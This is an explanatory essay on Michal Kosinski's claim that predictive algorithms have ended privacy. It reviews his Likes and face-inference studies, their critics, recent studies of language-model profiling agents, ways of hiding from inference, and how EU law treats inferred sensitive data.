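# Michal Kosinski's argument that predictive algorithms have ended privacy

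## What Kosinski claims and what he means by privacy

Michal Kosinski is a Polish-born psychologist who studies what computers can work out about people from their digital footprints, the records people leave by using devices and services or by passing in front of a camera. Since the 2010s he has argued that algorithms can estimate intimate traits, such as personality or sexual orientation, from these records, and that neither careful habits nor new laws can prevent it. He calls this condition a "post-privacy world" and argues that societies should therefore focus on making exposure less harmful. His own studies supply much of the evidence for the argument, and critics say that he is fatalistic or that the argument is a convenient excuse for the studies.

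Kosinski trained in psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, traditionally by questionnaire. *Michal Kosinski*, a Times Higher Education profile by Morgan (2018), reports that he was deputy director of Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre before he finished his doctorate. His colleague there, David Stillwell, had launched a Facebook app that gathered more than six million personality test results and, from users who opted in, four million profiles. The Centre's *Dr Michal Kosinski* dates the doctorate to 2014, after which he moved to California and taught organisational behaviour at Stanford's business school. Two speaker agencies, London Speaker Bureau and APB Speakers, now list him as a professor at the University of Hong Kong, both in pages titled *Michal Kosinski*. His own website gives his post as Stanford, as did a Polish science-news report from June, Nauka w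 Polsce's *Prof. Michał Kosiński* (2026). The website also says that he was behind the first press report, in 2015, on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of the 2018 scandal over Facebook users' data.

### Inference and disclosure

Kosinski's claim is about inference, which means estimating something a person has not disclosed from other data about them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, describes how researchers examined the chat archives of 80 ChatGPT users. In one example, a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and the chatbot stored a note that this person likes Nirvana, which the user had never said. The guess was reasonable and harmless, but it could have been wrong, since the user might have been picking music for a friend's party. If the user had typed "I like Nirvana", they would have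 disclosed the preference and known exactly what they had given away.

People choose what to disclose, and usually who hears it first, but others can infer personal information without the person making any such choice. These inferences can be wrong, and they can also reveal facts that the person does not know. Kosinski made the latter point in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *AI, Big Data, & the End of Privacy* (2019), a long interview that contains the fullest statement of his position. He said that we ask doctors and career counsellors for predictions about our lives that we could not make ourselves. Statistical models can now make the same kind of prediction from browsing histories, location logs or Facebook Likes, and the person may never find out. Ordinary discretion offers little protection against this, because people cannot deliberately withhold facts they do not know.

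### Three senses of privacy

"Privacy" has at least three senses that matter for Kosinski's argument, and the end of privacy would mean something different in each.

In one sense, people have privacy to the extent that others do not know things about them and cannot easily find out. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that the average person has always been protected online because investigating them was never worth the effort. Facts about someone could be public, scattered over a dozen websites, and still be private for practical purposes.

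Privacy can also mean control over one's information. On this view, a person who chooses to announce an illness publicly loses no privacy. But people do lose some privacy when a stranger has their diary, even if the stranger never opens it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove writes in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that many privacy laws aim to give individuals control over the personal data they choose to share. Such laws are poorly suited to inferred traits, which nobody chose to share.

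The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the last of the three, which she calls contextual integrity. On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. If a patient tells a doctor about their depression, the norms of medicine allow the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Whether someone loses privacy when more people know more about them depends on who those people are, how they came to know, and what the setting allows.

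Kosinski says we have lost privacy in the sense of not being known, though he uses a slightly unusual form of that idea. When the Psychology of Technology Institute asked him what "post-privacy" meant to him, he answered that "a determined third party" can already learn more about us than we would or should be comfortable with. His claim is about what an outsider could find out, and most people in a post-privacy world might well go through life without anyone bothering to look. By "learn" he means estimating a trait well enough to act on the estimate, which doesn't require certainty. In the same interview he compared human behaviour to a pair of dice, since anyone can work out the odds of a roll without being able to predict the next one. He also says outright that perfect prediction does not exist in *Michal Kosinski*, an undated statement published by the Austrian institute Academia Superior.

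In Kosinski's account, people also lose control over information about themselves, at least where it concerns inferred traits. He told Simmons (2021), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that surveillance cameras offer "no opt-in consent" and that people in public cannot hide their faces. But he does not think all control is lost. In 2019 he wanted citizens to have access to the data that Google and Facebook hold on them and to be free to take it elsewhere, and he spoke of companies using health data "with our consent". These views are consistent if we separate records from what they imply, since a person might regain a good deal of control over their records and have almost none over what others infer from them.

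Kosinski says very little about contextual integrity, and his proposals are only partly consistent with it. He wants rules on what companies may do with data, which is close to Nissenbaum's account. But he also suggests that Facebook and Google should share their data more widely, with startups, universities and governments. By Nissenbaum's standard, passing a menstrual-tracking record from a health app to a startup would clearly violate privacy unless the norms of health tracking allowed it. Someone who holds her view could accept everything Kosinski says about the power of algorithms and still deny that privacy is over. They would say that companies and governments are violating privacy norms on a very large scale, but that those norms still apply.

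### How his wording has changed

Kosinski's early warnings were conditional. In 2013 he, Stillwell and Thore Graepel of Microsoft Research published the paper that made his name, on predicting private traits from Facebook Likes. In its conclusion, as Morgan quotes it, they wrote that such predictions might "improve numerous products and services" but warned of "considerable negative implications", because anyone could apply the method to large numbers of people without their consent and without their noticing. Kosinski titled an opinion piece that year "With Big Data Comes Big Responsibility". His language suggests he expected that somebody might act on the warning, and Facebook did make Likes private by default within weeks of the paper's publication. He had more trouble interesting the public in the risks. He told Morgan that when he talked about them, people would ask him to explain how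 a fondness for curly fries predicts intelligence.

By 2017, Kosinski had moved from warning about the loss of privacy to predicting it. "Moving forward, there is going to be no privacy at all," he told an audience at the Computer History Museum in California on 19 May (Miyamoto, 2017, *AI, Social Media Data & Politics Collide*). He said that technologists who concentrate on protecting data were giving consumers false hope. The sooner people accepted the loss of privacy, he argued, the sooner they could discuss how to keep the post-privacy world a "habitable and safe and nice place to live in". People who quote him tend to omit his call for that discussion, though he has made it since at least this talk.

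Kosinski made much the same forecast in March 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. He told Morgan that "we are not going to have any privacy", basing this on a study in which a simple equation using around 200 Likes predicted people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did. In the profile, Morgan also writes that Kosinski believes no amount of legislation can avert the coming "hurricane", though only that word is a direct quotation and the rest is Morgan's paraphrase. Morgan quotes Kosinski as saying that the sooner we prepare for "this unpleasant future", the better protected we will be.

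By the interview of 1 August 2019, Kosinski was describing the loss of privacy as something that had already happened. "The war is lost," he told the Psychology of Technology Institute, and privacy is "already gone and we are just going to have less of it". Taken literally, the second quotation contradicts itself, since nobody can have less of something that is gone. He seems to be treating privacy as a matter of degree, with the decisive loss behind us and what remains still shrinking. The sentence about the lost war supports this reading, because it begins by conceding that "we should make efforts to slow down the erosion of our privacy". He went on to say that governments should regulate what can be done with data. So even at his bleakest, Kosinski supported both delay and regulation, though he thought neither would win the war.

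This makes the Stanford interview of August 2021 a smaller change in his position than it may seem. He told Simmons that policymakers should "step up" and create "regulatory guardrails" for face recognition, and that nobody should even think of training an algorithm to predict intimate traits before a legal framework exists. He sounded more hopeful about law, and was discussing one technology rather than privacy as a whole. But he also repeated that hiding one's face would achieve little, because voice recordings, clothing and purchase records reveal the same things.

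The mildest version of the claim comes from an episode of Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America, recorded apparently in early 2025 at the DLD conference in Munich, where Kosinski gave a keynote. According to the episode's summary, he believes that complete privacy protection "may be impossible" and favours social and legal systems that make invasions of privacy less dangerous. Because of the qualifiers "complete" and "may be", hardly anyone would dispute this claim, though many people dispute that the war is lost. But the summary is in the podcast's words, not his, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

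By the time of that episode, his research had already turned largely to the psychology of AI systems, which was also the subject of his 2025 keynote. His remarks in Nauka w Polsce in June 2026 were about why language models make things up. APB Speakers still advertises a talk by him called "The End of Privacy?", on what profiling can and cannot do. He gave a talk at Google in 2019 under the same title without the question mark, but that difference is weak evidence that his view has changed.

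### The argument in steps

Others announced the end of privacy well before Kosinski. Scott McNealy, the head of Sun Microsystems, said in 1999, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it," a line that Paleka and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. The remark contains no reasons and no remedy. Kosinski's position is closer to that of the science-fiction writer David Brin, who argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that surveillance would spread regardless and that citizens should insist on being able to watch those who watch them. But Brin worried mainly about what cameras record, while Kosinski worries about what algorithms can infer.

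Kosinski has made his argument piecemeal, in interviews and talks. It consists of four claims of fact, a conclusion and a piece of advice.

1. Ordinary traces reveal private traits. Likes, browsing histories, location logs and photographs all carry information about personality, politics, sexuality and much else, and algorithms can extract it quickly and cheaply. The tools need not be special ones. In his 2019 example, a client hands off-the-shelf software a thousand faces of "type A" and a thousand of "type B", and only the client knows what the letters stand for.

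2. People cannot stop leaving traces. The chief executive of a big company can give up a smartphone because there are assistants to carry one, Kosinski told Academia Superior, but a single mother working two jobs cannot. Even someone who closed every account would still drive past cameras that record number plates and faces. Disguise does not help for long either: if liberals all took to wearing cowboy hats, he told Simmons, the algorithm would be wrong a few times and then learn to ignore hats.

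3. Law cannot bind everyone who can analyse the traces. A country can regulate Google, Facebook and perhaps its own government. It cannot regulate the Russian government, or hackers, or small companies that no regulator has noticed and that have nothing to lose.

4. The services people want depend on the same data. People like health apps that track their cycles and activity, and they want those apps to work. Advertisers' interest in some users' data also pays for search engines that poorer users get free. It is very hard, Kosinski says, to talk people into technology that is less efficient, more expensive and more boring.

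5. So privacy cannot be preserved. Individuals and governments can slow its erosion, but a determined outsider will still be able to learn almost anyone's intimate traits.

6. So effort should go into making exposure less harmful. In 2019 he proposed breaking up data monopolies, regulating the uses of data, teaching people which uses are good and bad, and letting them carry their own data from one company to another.

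## How much algorithms can infer about a person

Kosinski has himself tested the claim that ordinary traces reveal private traits, and the oldest evidence for it is the 2013 paper on Facebook Likes. He, Stillwell and Graepel had Likes, questionnaire scores and profile details from about 58,000 American volunteers. They made a grid with a row for each person and a column for each of some 55,000 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had liked something. Almost all of the grid was empty. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they compressed the columns into 100 components with a technique called singular value decomposition. Each component stands, roughly, for a pattern of Likes that tend to go together. They then used regression to estimate each trait from a person's 100 scores, and checked the estimates on people whose data they had held back.

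For traits with two possible values, the paper gives these results:

| What the model had to tell apart | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 73% |
| Drug users and non-users | 65% |
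| People whose parents did or did not stay together until they were 21 | 60% |

Few of these predictions relied on giveaways. Fewer than 5% of the gay users, for instance, had liked an explicitly gay group.

For traits that come in degrees, the paper reports correlations, where 0 means the estimate carries no information and 1 means it is perfect. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence, 0.29 for conscientiousness and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Later work on personality has found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which correlations between social media footprints and the five main personality traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.40. Income is about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook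 profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of 0.43.

Kosinski's best-known comparison comes from a 2015 paper he wrote with Wu Youyou and Stillwell. They asked people's Facebook friends and relatives to fill in a short personality questionnaire about them, then checked whether the humans or a model using Likes came closer to the people's own answers on a longer one. The model's average correlation with those answers was 0.56 and the humans' was 0.49. The model needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. By these figures, the "around 200" Likes that Kosinski cited to Morgan in 2018 are enough to beat a parent or sibling but not a husband or wife. The slip is small, since the average participant had 227 Likes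 and the model was then only just behind the spouses. A bigger caveat is that the study tested how well the humans and the model could guess a person's questionnaire answers, which is much less than knowing the person.

### What the percentages mean

The percentages in the table are values of the area under the curve, or AUC. The 88% for gay men means that if one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, there is an 88% chance that the model gives the gay man the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%. The figure does not mean that the model labelled 88% of men correctly. Comparing two men is easier than judging a single stranger's profile, because exactly one of the two is certain to have the trait.

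How often a test is right when it flags someone depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. If 50 of 1,000 people (5%) have a trait, and a test is right 80% of the time both for those who have it and for those who don't, the test flags 40 of the 50. It also flags 20% of the other 950, or 190 people. Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, about 17%, have the trait. Predicting that nobody has the trait would be correct for 95% of the 1,000 people.

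(The example is, if anything, generous. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a model with an AUC of 80% labels only about 72% of each group correctly.)

The test is still useful. A flagged person is three and a half times as likely to have the trait as a person picked at random, and an advertiser would pay for a list like that. But if the police arrested everyone on it, 190 of the 230 arrests would be mistakes. Whether a given accuracy is alarming therefore depends heavily on what somebody does with the predictions and how much harm a mistake does, and the person harmed is usually not the one running the test.

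### What the face studies detect

In 2018 Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study of sexual orientation that used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site, all of white users. They ran each photograph through an existing face-recognition network, which turns a face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple regression on those numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, the model correctly picked out the gay person in 81% of pairs of men and 71% of pairs of women. With five photographs of each person, it was right for 91% and 83% of pairs. Human judges looking at single photographs were right for 61% and 54%.

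Wang and Kosinski recognized the base-rate problem and simulated it. They drew a sample of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with at least five photographs of each man, and had the model rank them by how likely they were to be gay. Of the 100 men ranked highest, 47 were gay. So although the model can tell which of two men is gay 91% of the time when one is gay and the other straight, it was wrong about more than half of the top 100 and missed 23 of the 70 gay men. It was more accurate at the very top of the ranking, where nine of the first ten men were gay. The model would therefore be a poor way to find every gay man in a town but a fairly reliable way to find a few.

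Kosinski's 2021 study tested whether an algorithm could infer people's politics from their profile pictures. According to a summary on Newswise, it used pictures of more than a million people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the algorithm correctly distinguished the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs. Part of that accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and white people lean conservative in these countries, but the paper reports 69% for pairs matched on age, gender and ethnicity. Such figures are still high enough to worry about, according to the summary, because "even modestly accurate predictions can have tremendous impact when applied to large populations", as in elections. That seems right about propaganda, since a campaign can benefit even if half its messages are wasted. It is weaker support for the claim that an outsider can learn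 almost anyone's intimate traits, because that claim is about individuals.

Critics accepted that the 2018 model could sort the photographs but disputed what it was detecting. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, both then at Google, and the psychologist Alexander Todorov published their objection in January 2018 as *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differ, on average, in how often they wear make-up, glasses and facial hair. They argued that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger, so an apparent difference in bone structure could come from camera angle. They also found that, for pairs of women, a rule using only eyeshadow, with a coin toss when it gave no answer, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions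 about appearance raised that to 70%, almost exactly the neural network's accuracy from one photograph.

In his 2019 interview with the Psychology of Technology Institute, Kosinski answered that gay people's pictures had been less typical of their gender in both grooming and facial shape, and that the two were hard to separate in unstandardised photographs. He added that the distinction was "somewhat irrelevant" to privacy because the risks are equally serious either way. Changing their grooming would not help gay people much, for the same reason that wearing cowboy hats would not hide liberals for long.

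Kosinski is right about the photographs in the study, because a stranger who downloaded them could run the model and get the same answers whatever it was responding to. But what it responds to matters when the photograph comes from somewhere else. People choose a dating picture to attract a particular kind of partner, so it may well be the most revealing picture of themselves they ever publish. A passport photo or a frame from a street camera has no such purpose. A gay man in a country that imprisons gay men also has good reason not to look like an openly gay American. If the model mostly picks up grooming and self-presentation, it will work worst on the people Kosinski is most worried about.

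In 2019 John Leuner repeated the work on predicting sexual orientation from faces, using 20,910 new dating photographs, and got 68% for men and 77% for women. He found no link between orientation and the angle of the head, which counts against one of the critics' suggestions. But a model given only heavily blurred faces, with little left but colour and brightness, still scored 63% and 72%, which is hard to explain by the shape of the face.

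In a 2024 follow-up on politics, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang added the controls that critics had wanted. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions, a fixed head position and no jewellery or make-up. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's estimates correlated with political orientation at 0.22, and human raters did about as well, at 0.21. The face itself therefore seems to carry a little political information, which many people had doubted. If we assume the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means the algorithm would pick the more conservative of two random participants about 57% of the time. The 72% from 2021 is not quite comparable, because it came from comparing declared liberals with declared conservatives and left out everybody in between. Nobody seems to have run the same controlled test for sexual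 orientation, so we don't know how far the 2018 result depends on self-presentation.

### Present traits and future lives

All of these studies estimate something already true of a person, but in the 2019 interview Kosinski also included "future behaviors or potential" among the things that others can now discover quickly and cheaply. He speculated that AI might one day map the possible outcomes of a human life as it maps those of a chess game.

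The best-known test of that idea is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Sociologists had followed some 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables on each family, covering the years from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could use any method, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a basic regression using four variables chosen by a sociologist.

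Many people took this as proof that lives are unpredictable, and it does fit poorly with the chess analogy. But Kosinski's own results look better by comparison than they are, because the two literatures use different measures. Explaining 20% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, slightly better than the 0.43 between Likes and openness, which newspapers reported as a triumph of prediction. The 5% for evictions and the other outcomes corresponds to about 0.22, the same as for politics and laboratory photographs. It would be odd to treat one set of results as the end of privacy and the other as a failure. Taken together, the studies show that algorithms predict a few things very well (ethnicity, gender, age) and many others modestly, and that they predict future outcomes modestly at best.

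More data may not close the gap. In a study published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length and found that part of the error came from events after the data ended at age nine, such as a death in the family. A person's sexuality or religion, by contrast, already exists and leaves traces every day, so a better algorithm at least has something to find.

### Language models and agents

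Kosinski's models needed thousands of labelled examples for each trait, whereas a large language model needs only an instruction and can read diaries, photographs and contact lists that nobody has arranged in a table. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, the study closest to Kosinski's own work, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that asked 465 American volunteers for the permissions that social media apps commonly request. They then sent the volunteers' contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photographs to two freely available models. The system returned five statements about each person in under three minutes on average, and the volunteers rated them.

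They rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% inaccurate to some degree. Many statements concerned sensitive data, including medical conditions (8.5%), religion (4.5%), politics (2.4%) and sexual orientation (1.4%). Some were real inferences. The system used the names of organisations in one user's contact list to conclude that the user was probably a Mormon, and used how another user's neighbourhood votes to conclude that the user leaned Democrat. Others were closer to copying, such as one volunteer's insurance policy number.

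Kosinski's critics would recognise the kinds of mistakes the system made. A third were wrong guesses about income, often because the model treated people in a rich area as rich. About 12% attached a true fact to the wrong person. In one case the system inferred from photographs of someone standing next to a horse that the phone's user owned or rode one, but the person in the pictures was the user's daughter.

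Radway and colleagues plausibly regard these accuracy figures as a lower bound, since they used modest computers and off-the-shelf models. But the ratings may also overstate the system's accuracy. Almost a quarter of the statements were about "you or someone close to you", and such statements are much easier to get right than ones about the user alone. One statement described a user as owning a home in the suburbs on a moderate to high income, which fits millions of Americans. The volunteers judged whether each statement was true, but nobody measured how often a sensible guess would have been true.

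Other researchers have tested a different task, in which a model is given a person's name and searches the web. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to look up next, that starts with a person's name and employer or university. On 30 computer scientists, the best version found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct, for less than $3 per person. Human analysts found 15 facts per person and made no mistakes. For a second group of 30 volunteers from varied occupations, who checked the results themselves, the agent averaged 68 confirmed facts in about six minutes, with 92% accuracy. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind those publicly available today.

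The 92% mostly measures an easier task than the 49% from the smartphone study. A large share of the facts were career details and achievements that someone had already published, and computer scientists publish a lot about themselves. The agent did make some inferences by combining sources. For one volunteer, it compared the locations on posts about cafés and restaurants in two cities and worked out the person's weekly commute, family home location and approximate wealth, none of which appeared on any single page.

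Agents can also find the person behind a pseudonym, and people often use pseudonyms to write what they would not write under their own names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched accounts by what their owners had written. In their best setting, they found up to 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of their proposed matches correct; the best older method found almost none. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* puts the cost at one to four dollars per profile. A match gives whoever makes it a named person with a much longer online record, though it isn't trait inference in Kosinski's sense.

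In the most thorough test so far, published on 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues had an agent write dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, using free and paid sources that anyone can query. Antipov (2026) gives the figures in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered the questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and around 80% found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover.

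The researchers also hired three private detectives to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The detectives spent about four hours per case and got 55% right, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that accuracy for $16 and got 78% right for $70. Seven people is a small sample, and the detectives could not interview anyone or visit an address, as they normally would, but they were allowed to use AI tools.

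The agent mostly pieced together recorded facts, with some deduction. It compared the dates of one man's relationship with his partner with those of an earlier relationship, noticed that they overlapped, and so uncovered an affair he thought he had hidden. It worked out another volunteer's address from the family's e-mail domain, which contained the street's initials and the house number. Both findings rest on facts a reader can check, whereas a model trained on Likes estimates a probability from what similar people tend to do. Such a finding is therefore more dangerous to the individual than a score from a face, because it is much harder to deny. But the method works only if somebody has left the facts where an agent can reach them, while Kosinski's kind of inference can, in principle, reveal a trait that nobody has ever written down.

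The dossiers contained errors too. Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one, and a close check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false. At that rate, a dossier with 300 statements would contain nine false ones. One error was harmless: the agent took a Facebook page for a family's cat to be the volunteer's sister's. But according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), about 13% of the false statements that the researchers assessed could have done serious harm. In one dossier, the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. A stranger who had read twelve thousand mostly accurate words about that person would have had little reason to doubt the accusation.

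## Whether individuals or laws can prevent the inferences

Kosinski is mostly right that people cannot stop leaving traces, but they have more choice than his examples suggest. The single mother who cannot give up her smartphone can still refuse a weather app access to her contacts. Without that permission, the app cannot do what Radway and colleagues' app did and pass her contacts to a language model.

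Other people's choices limit how much this helps. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, a prominent defender of privacy, acknowledges in Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz* (2026) that people who share their genetic data also share their relatives' data without the relatives' consent. Street cameras also film people without their consent.

Kosinski's argument that an algorithm would learn to ignore cowboy hats worn by liberals holds only if someone keeps supplying the algorithm with data on which hat wearers are liberals, a condition he doesn't mention. The algorithm could adapt this way if a whole movement changed its habits, but one cautious person in a hat would not change what it learns. That person's main difficulty is that the algorithm may still infer their politics from other data.

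### Hiding Likes and rewriting posts

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, rebuilt the 2013 Likes model using about 165,000 American Facebook users to estimate how much a cautious person would have to hide. For each trait, they assumed that an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed the Likes that most raised each targeted person's score, one at a time, until the person dropped out of that group. On average this took seven or eight Likes, out of a couple of hundred. People who had the trait had to hide about ten, compared with fewer than six for people the model had misclassified. Muslims whom the model had correctly identified had to hide 28.

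This is a better result for individuals than Kosinski's account suggests, but users don't know which Likes are revealing unless the company tells them. A company can also make hiding harder. When the researchers switched to a cruder model that counts every Like as separate evidence, the average number of Likes a user had to hide rose from seven or eight to about 50, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Someone who has just dropped out of the top 10% also still ranks above almost everyone else, so an outsider who uses a lower cutoff will still identify them.

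The protection from hiding Likes also fades as users add new ones. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, simulated the passage of time by setting aside half of each user's Likes, hiding the revealing ones among the rest, and then gradually restoring the first half. Once the number of Likes had doubled, hiding individual Likes still worked for only 22% of the users the model had classified as men, while hiding whole topics, including later Likes on those topics, still worked for 87%. One user avoided the label "Republican" by hiding two pages, "Conservative" and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, but only until he liked more pages, whereas hiding everything to do with right-wing politics and Christianity kept working.

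The same study is relevant to Kosinski's claim that the services people want depend on the data that exposes them. After users hid the Likes that revealed their gender, politics or sexual orientation, the models could still predict their personalities almost as well in most cases. A service could therefore ignore what a user wants to keep private and still personalise a good deal. Some services could collect even less data. A menstrual-tracking app, for example, can work with records that never leave the phone. Kosinski is right that people won't accept worse technology for the sake of privacy, but protecting privacy may not make the technology much worse.

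What people write is harder to protect than what they like. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short comments from which a language model could infer something about the writer, such as their age or occupation. The participants were only slightly better than chance at spotting what it could infer. When the researchers told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time. In one comment, the writer mentioned that people respected them more for driving them around after they turned 30, and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the driving to "gave them rides", but the model still inferred the occupation. In ordinary life nobody tells people which trait their writing reveals, so their success rate is probably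 below 28%.

Better software can prevent more of these inferences. In *Stop Tracking Me!*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite invented comments, which cut the share of traits that GPT-4o guessed correctly from 71% to 27%. On a second set of comments, the share fell from 71% to 34%. In a test with a smaller model, rewriting hid the writer's location very well but hardly affected guesses about income. The researchers also added a string of text that made some open models refuse to guess, which brought accuracy below 5%. A determined outsider could presumably delete the string or try another model.

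The outsider also gains an advantage over time. A comment from which GPT-4o can't infer personal details will still be online when somebody runs a much better model on it, and most people have years of old posts that no software ever rewrote.

### What the platforms changed

Platforms can do more than users can. The timing suggests that the 2013 paper may have led Facebook to make Likes private by default, though Morgan doesn't show that it did. After the change, a stranger trying Kosinski's best-known method on somebody's profile would often find no Likes to use. The social network X made a similar change in 2024, when it hid users' likes from other people. *When “Likers” Go Private* (2026) examines the effects of X's change.

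Neither change stopped the platform itself from using the data. Facebook's new default also did not stop Cambridge Analytica, whose data came from an app that collected information about its users and their friends in 2014. Still, a default setting protects people who have never thought about privacy and requires no effort from them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing can be done.

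### What European law now covers

Kosinski's main argument about law is that it cannot bind the Russian government, hackers or small companies that nobody is watching. That is true, but most of the organisations that could use an inference against an ordinary European are employers, insurers, banks and advertisers, which authorities can find and fine. European law covers what these organisations collect and, to some extent, what they infer.

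The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to use sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the authorities put the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that these names were protected because readers could usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from them. In 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. An inference can therefore count as sensitive even if it is uncertain, as the inferences Kosinski studies always are.

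Both rulings still stand, but the first nearly lost much of its force. In 2025 a leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, would have limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, while a pattern of visits to a clinic or a political website would have lost it. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal that November (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

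The published proposal contains new exceptions, including two listed in Mondaq's *EU digital omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. One covers developing and operating AI systems, subject to safeguards, and the other covers checking a person's identity with biometric data under that person's control. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that these exceptions would weaken protection for both inferred and explicit sensitive data. The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and accepted the use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards. The European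 Parliament still had to settle its position before the final negotiations could begin.

The EU's AI Act bans almost exactly what Kosinski's face studies did. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in June 2026 but kept its main provisions and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states gave their final approval later that month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban on biometric inference does not cover personality or intelligence. Nor does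 it cover inferences from Likes, purchases or writing, for which companies must consider the GDPR instead.

None of these measures help people whose own government persecutes them. A European Union ban will not stop a government that imprisons gay men from trying to find more of them, and that country's own laws are part of the danger. Kosinski returns to this case most often, and here his pessimism about law seems justified.

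### Traits that nobody has named

Solove gives two reasons why it is hard for laws to prevent inferences, even by the companies they cover. The first is that most privacy laws depend on notice and consent. A company tells people what it will collect, and they agree or decline without knowing what it will infer. Solove's example is the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, although the customers thought they were revealing only what they had bought.

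The other reason concerns sensitive data. If a law ignores inferences, a company can infer what it may not collect. If the law covers them, as the Court of Justice says the GDPR does, a supermarket's till receipts may be health data, and Solove thinks such laws become nearly impossible to comply with. He is right that this is a serious problem, but it is a problem for laws that sort data into kinds and ask people to consent, and a legislature can regulate in other ways. Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should focus on harm and risk instead of on whether data are sensitive.

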